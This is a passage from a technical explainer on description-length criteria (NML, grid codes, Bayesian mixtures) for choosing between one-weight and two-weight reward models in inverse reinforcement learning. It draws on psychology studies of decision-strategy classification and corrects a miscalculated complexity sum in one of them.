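Nine codes select two weights and seven select one, but the reasons for the difference are more useful than the count, since anyone can add more codes of the sort they favour. The largest margins for one weight come from the eight-bit grid and the widest prior, which penalise every extra weight heavily, and the two-bit result depends on where the grid values fall. Calculated spacing, NML and Jeffreys' prior all tie the penalty to how well the record distinguishes between weights, and their margins are within 0.2 bits of one another. On balance, the record favours separate weights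 by about a bit and a half, unless the analyst had expected much stronger preferences than these.

For an offer of one apple or one berry, the one-weight family gives a 50% chance of taking the apple, and the two-weight family gives 86%. An analyst who needs a prediction more than a choice between the families can average the two predictions, giving each family a weight of 2^(−total). The average is 76% with the NML totals and 68% with the two-bit grid. The two codes select different families, but their averaged predictions are fairly close.

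### What a margin means

A margin of K bits means that the winning code gives the record 2^K times the probability the losing code gives it. The margin also limits how often the losing code's distribution could have produced such a result. If records come from a distribution P and a rival code has the distribution Q, the average of Q/P over records from P is the sum of P × Q/P, which is the sum of Q and so at most 1. Since Q/P is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the rival code beats the true one by K bits or more with probability at most 2^(−K). Grünwald's limit on how often anyone can compress fair coin flips is the special case in which P gives every record the same probability.

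For the NML margin of 1.45 bits, the bound is 37%, which is weak evidence against one weight. The bound also applies to the one-weight NML distribution, which doesn't match the behavior of any single agent. To cover every agent with a single fruit weight, the analyst has to subtract the one-weight complexity of 3.11 bits from the margin, because the NML code can be that much longer than the code for the agent's actual weight. With a margin of 1.45 bits, the bound then rules nothing out. Lowering it to 1% requires a margin of about 9.8 bits before the subtraction.

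These bounds are cautious. An agent that takes any fruit 75% of the time would produce a two-weight lead of 1.45 bits or more in about 3% of records. This figure is the sum of the probabilities of all the apple and berry counts that give such a lead, and computing it is practical only in small examples.

If an analyst tries 16 codes for the larger family and reports whichever does best, the bound on the chance that at least one wins by K bits becomes 16 times larger. The analyst should then subtract 4 bits from the margin, which would eliminate every lead for two weights in the table.

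The bound assumes a true distribution, but the two-weight NML code describes the agent's choices in 1.45 fewer bits even if the agent doesn't follow the softmax rule.

### When more data settle the question

Suppose the agent makes more choices in the same proportions, taking 90% of apples and 60% of berries. The fit gap grows in proportion to the number of choices, so ten times as many choices give a gap of 36.5 bits. The penalties grow only logarithmically. Grünwald and Roos show that, for well-behaved families and records, NML, mixtures and well-designed two-part codes stay within a constant number of bits of one another. The next table shows how many bits shorter the description is with two weights than with one, with negative numbers where one weight gives the shorter description.

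| Code | 40 choices | 80 choices | 400 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits per weight | −0.14 | 1.73 | 16.66 |
| Eight bits per weight | −4.35 | −0.70 | 28.52 |
| NML | 1.45 | 4.66 | 32.80 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 1.62 | 4.79 | 32.87 |
| Mixture, flat prior from −100 to 100 | −2.70 | 0.42 | 28.45 |

With 400 choices, the two-weight reward is selected on the grid from −4 to 4 at every precision from 2 to 36 bits. At 37 bits, encoding the second weight takes more bits than it saves. With a flat prior on the weights, the analyst would have to allow weights as large as tens of billions before the one-weight reward was selected, compared with about 15 for the original record. The bound for the NML margin with 400 choices is about one in seven billion, or one in 290 million if it has to cover every single-weight agent.

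At one bit per weight, the grid has only the values −2 and 2. Both fruits get a weight of 2, so the grid is too coarse to express the difference between them. The second weight therefore adds a bit without shortening the encoding of the record, however long the record is.

A fixed grid can also give the right family but poor weights. At two bits per weight, the selected weights remain 3 and 1. With 400 choices, this rounding lengthens the two-weight description by 18.4 bits. If the analyst lets the precision vary, the shortest two-weight description of the longer record uses three bits per weight, and its predictions for larger trades are close to those of the exact weights.

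The code can affect which reward is selected for much longer when the preference is slight. An agent that takes 76% of apples and 74% of berries must make roughly 16,500 choices before NML favours two weights. A code that adds one more bit for the second weight needs almost 3,000 more choices.

More data also help less if the number of parameters grows with the dataset. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. At eight bits per parameter, a crude code would use about 26 bits per trip to encode the reward function, so the choice of precision could still matter even with this much data.

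### Testing the criterion on known strategies

Psychologists infer decision strategies from choices in a similar way, and have tested description-length criteria on simulated people whose strategies they know. In 2014, Hilbig and Moshagen developed one method for inferring these strategies. In their task, a person decides which of two products is better from the ratings of four experts, some of whom predict quality better than others. Someone using a weighted additive strategy adds up the ratings, weighting better experts more heavily. Someone using equal weights counts the favourable ratings, as the one-weight family counts pieces of fruit. Someone using take-the-best follows the best expert who rates the products differently. The fourth strategy is guessing.

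Bröder and Schiffer's earlier method assumed that a person makes errors at the same rate on every type of item, but people usually make more errors when the options are close, as the softmax rule implies. Hilbig and Moshagen simulated 1,000 people who weighted the ratings and chose by a softmax rule. The earlier method correctly classified fewer than 30% of them as weighted additive and left 67% unclassified.

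Their solution was a probabilistic version of the weighted additive strategy. It allows a different error rate for each of three types of item, but no rate may exceed 50%, and the rate may not rise as the difference between the weighted sums grows. This model has three parameters, as does a model in which the three error rates can take any value. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gives both the same penalty, so the ordered model can at best tie. But the ordered model can fit far fewer records. Capping the three rates at 50% halves the Fisher information integral three times, and the ordering keeps one of six possible orders, so the integral falls to 1/48 of its value. The approximate complexity is therefore 5.6 bits lower.

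Hilbig and Moshagen used this Fisher information approximation to compare the strategies. With 1,000 simulated people for each of four strategies and 30 trials per item type, they recovered the right strategy 97.4% of the time overall and 93.2% of the time for guessing, the lowest rate. It was harder to tell the constant-error and probabilistic versions of the weighted additive strategy apart, which they did 85% of the time with 30 trials per item type and 96% with 100.

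They give 27 trials per item type as the minimum for this design, and the reason shows how the approximation can fail. With n trials per item type, the approximate complexities are

one shared error rate: ½ log₂(3n/2π) + log₂(π/2)

three ordered error rates: (3/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂(π³/48).

Under the approximation, three ordered rates and one shared rate are equally flexible at n = 26.5. With fewer trials, the ordered rates appear less flexible, which is impossible because a shared rate is the special case in which the three are equal. The exact NML sum for the ordered rates is always at least as large as the sum for the shared rate.

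These recovery rates assume that the person uses one of the listed strategies. To test the method without that assumption, Hilbig and Moshagen simulated 1,000 people who used an unlisted strategy. The method classified 93% of them as using equal weights and the other 7% as guessing. When they added a baseline model with three unconstrained error rates, that model scored best for 99.9% of these people. Recovery of the listed strategies fell only slightly, to 96.8%.

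The fruit record doesn't allow a similar check, because two weights can reproduce any pair of rates for apples and berries. Adding choices between an apple and a berry would allow one, because the two weights already imply a rate for those choices and a baseline could fit the observed rate separately. If the baseline did better, the analyst would know that neither family describes the agent well.

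### Changing the criterion without changing the models

Hilbig and Moshagen also applied both methods to 79 people, who made 32 choices for each item type. The earlier method left more than a third of them unclassified. The new one left only three unclassified and assigned most of the others to the probabilistic weighted additive strategy. Of the people assigned to that strategy, the earlier method had left 59% unclassified and had classified 41% as weighted additive with a constant error rate.

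The new method changed the models, the criterion and the treatment of poor fits together, so these results do not measure the effect of replacing BIC with a description-length criterion. The earlier method had no probabilistic strategy to select, and it excluded strategies that failed a test of fit or had too many errors.

Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen's poster *Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions* gives a cleaner comparison. They classified 104 people twice with the same set of strategies, first by NML and then by Bayes factors, which compare the probabilities that Bayesian mixtures give to the data. NML assigned 46% of people to the constant-error weighted additive strategy and 32% to the probabilistic version. Bayes factors reversed the two percentages, so at least one person in seven changed category.

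Under both criteria, however, 78% of people weighted the ratings in one way or the other, so the way people combined the ratings was a more stable finding than the pattern of their errors. In reward inference, an analyst might similarly find that the codes select the same reward family but different noise rules, so it helps to report the two separately.

The claim in the poster's discussion that NML favours probabilistic strategies more strongly contradicts the printed percentages. NML also assigned fewer people than Bayes factors did to the probabilistic version of take-the-best, 2% against 3%. Either the claim or the labels must be wrong, but the poster alone does not show which.

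### An impossible complexity

Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or “error”?*, used NML to compare strategies with different kinds of inconsistency. In some of their models, a person departed from one strategy at a constant error rate, capped at 3% or 20%. In others, the person switched between two or three strategies without making errors. They simulated 25 people who each made 30 choices of two types, and report that NML and BIC selected the same model for 76% of them.

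The reported complexity sum of the single-strategy models is about 0.56, but no such sum can be below 1. Any one member of the family assigns probabilities to all possible records that add up to 1, and the best-fitting member for each record assigns it at least as high a probability.

The main cause is that the sum leaves out the binomial coefficients. Davis-Stober and Brown describe each record by two counts, and most pairs of counts can arise from many sequences of choices. For example, a person can choose an option 15 times out of 30 in about 155 million orders. When an analyst compares models on one person's record, the coefficients are the same for every model and cancel, but in the complexity sum each pair of counts needs its own coefficient.

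The printed scores support this. One simulated person made 52 of 60 choices in line with a strategy. Without the coefficients, the natural logarithm of the best fit is −23.56. Subtracting the logarithm of 0.56 gives −22.98, the score in the paper.

The omission does not completely explain the figure, because it alone would give a sum of about 1.01, with 1 from the record without errors and 0.013 from all the others. The program probably also kept the error rate at 1% or above. The record without errors would then contribute only 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.547, and the total would be 0.56.

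With the coefficients restored and no lower limit, the sums are 1.91 for an error limit of 3% and 3.70 for a limit of 20%. Mixtures of two strategies have sums of 7.55 or 10.4, depending on the pair, and the mixture of three has 33.7. The paper's figures for the mixtures were about 2 and 3, so the penalty on the three-strategy mixture was far too small.

Correcting the sums changes the NML winner for three of the 25 simulated people, each time to the model that BIC had selected. The two criteria then agree on 22 people, and for the other three the NML winner is among the models tied for first under BIC. The paper's explanation that BIC over-penalises the three-strategy mixture is reasonable in principle, but these 25 records no longer support it. The published 76% should therefore not be cited as a measure of how often the two criteria agree. Even a corrected figure would measure only agreement,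 not accuracy, because the researchers drew the choice probabilities at random and no listed strategy was correct.

The same mistake is harder to spot in the fruit example. Without the coefficients, the complexity sum is 2.04 instead of 6.29 for 20 choices, and 2.02 instead of 8.61 for 40 choices. Both sums are above 1, so the simplest test misses the mistake. The second weight then seems to add 1.04 bits of complexity instead of 2.20, and two weights lead by 2.61 bits instead of 1.45. For an agent that took 17 apples and 13 berries, the analyst would select two weights when the correct NML code selects one.

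A few further checks would catch this error or others like it:

- Adding choices of the same kind can never reduce the complexity sum. The fall from 2.04 to 2.02 is therefore a warning.
- A family that contains another can't have a smaller sum. The paper reports sums for the 3% and 20% error limits that agree to four decimal places, which should raise suspicion even though it does not break the rule.
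- The program should reproduce a case that someone can work out by hand. For two apple offers, the sum is 2.5, and leaving out the coefficients gives 2.25.
- A mixture must never give a longer description than a two-part code with the same prior and grid.
- All totals must use the same unit. Davis-Stober and Brown report natural logarithms, so their differences need multiplying by 1.44 to give bits.

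Estimating complexity by sampling creates another risk. In a second analysis, Davis-Stober and Brown re-examined eight people from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on whether preferences can be circular. Each person chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles, which allows about 17 trillion combinations of counts. Davis-Stober and Brown estimated each complexity from 10,000 samples. As with the apple offers, if those samples covered the combinations evenly, they would include hardly any of the nearly error-free records that dominate the sums for single strategies. The finding that only two of the eight had circular preferences needs better complexity estimates before anyone relies on it.

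### From strategies to reward functions

The evidence from strategies carries over best to simple, one-off choices. Hilbig and Moshagen's probabilistic chooser uses a weighted sum and a softmax rule, and the two-weight family describes the fruit choices the same way. Rawat and Rust show that models of sequential choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning share the same softmax probabilities. A criterion that distinguishes weighting from counting in product ratings should therefore be able to make a similar distinction in the fruit choices.

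But the strategies had no unknown weights, because the experimenters fixed how much each expert's rating should count. The only free parameters were error rates or the proportions of a mixture, so the experiment did not address how to code the weights, which is the main question for reward inference. Participants were also judging which product was better, a question with a correct answer, and their choices did not affect what came next. In a sequential task, the analyst also has to make assumptions about the agent's beliefs and patience. Finally, success at identifying strategies does not help in choosing between equivalent reward functions, a problem that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also describes.

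No paper published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare crude and refined codes on reward functions. Researchers could do so by applying several codes to the same models and data, which some recent work already supplies. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares reward models that differ only in their parametric form, and *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) tests how well four estimators recover individual preferences under five choice rules.

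Qu, He and colleagues (2023) ran the closest earlier test in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*. They compared five reward families, each containing the one before it, on a simulated control task. Their penalty was a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family can fit random noise. With 1,000 demonstrations in each of 50 trials, they usually selected the third family, the smallest that contained the true reward.

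Qu and colleagues' results also depend on sample size. Their penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so a small data set favours a simpler family. Description-length penalties shrink faster per choice. When the fruit record grows from 40 choices to 400, the NML penalty per choice for the second weight falls to about a sixth of its former size, whereas a square-root rule would leave it at about a third. They used only one kind of penalty, so their experiment does not show how often a different one would have changed the selected family.

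A direct test would count the mistakes under each code for agents whose rewards are known. For 40 fruit choices, the analyst can calculate the error rates exactly instead of simulating them. If an agent takes every fruit 75% of the time, NML wrongly selects two weights in about 9% of records, while the eight-bit grid does so in about 0.1%. If the agent takes apples 90% of the time and berries 60%, NML wrongly selects one weight in about 27% of records and the eight-bit grid in about 85%. With 400 choices from this second agent, both codes would almost always select two weights.
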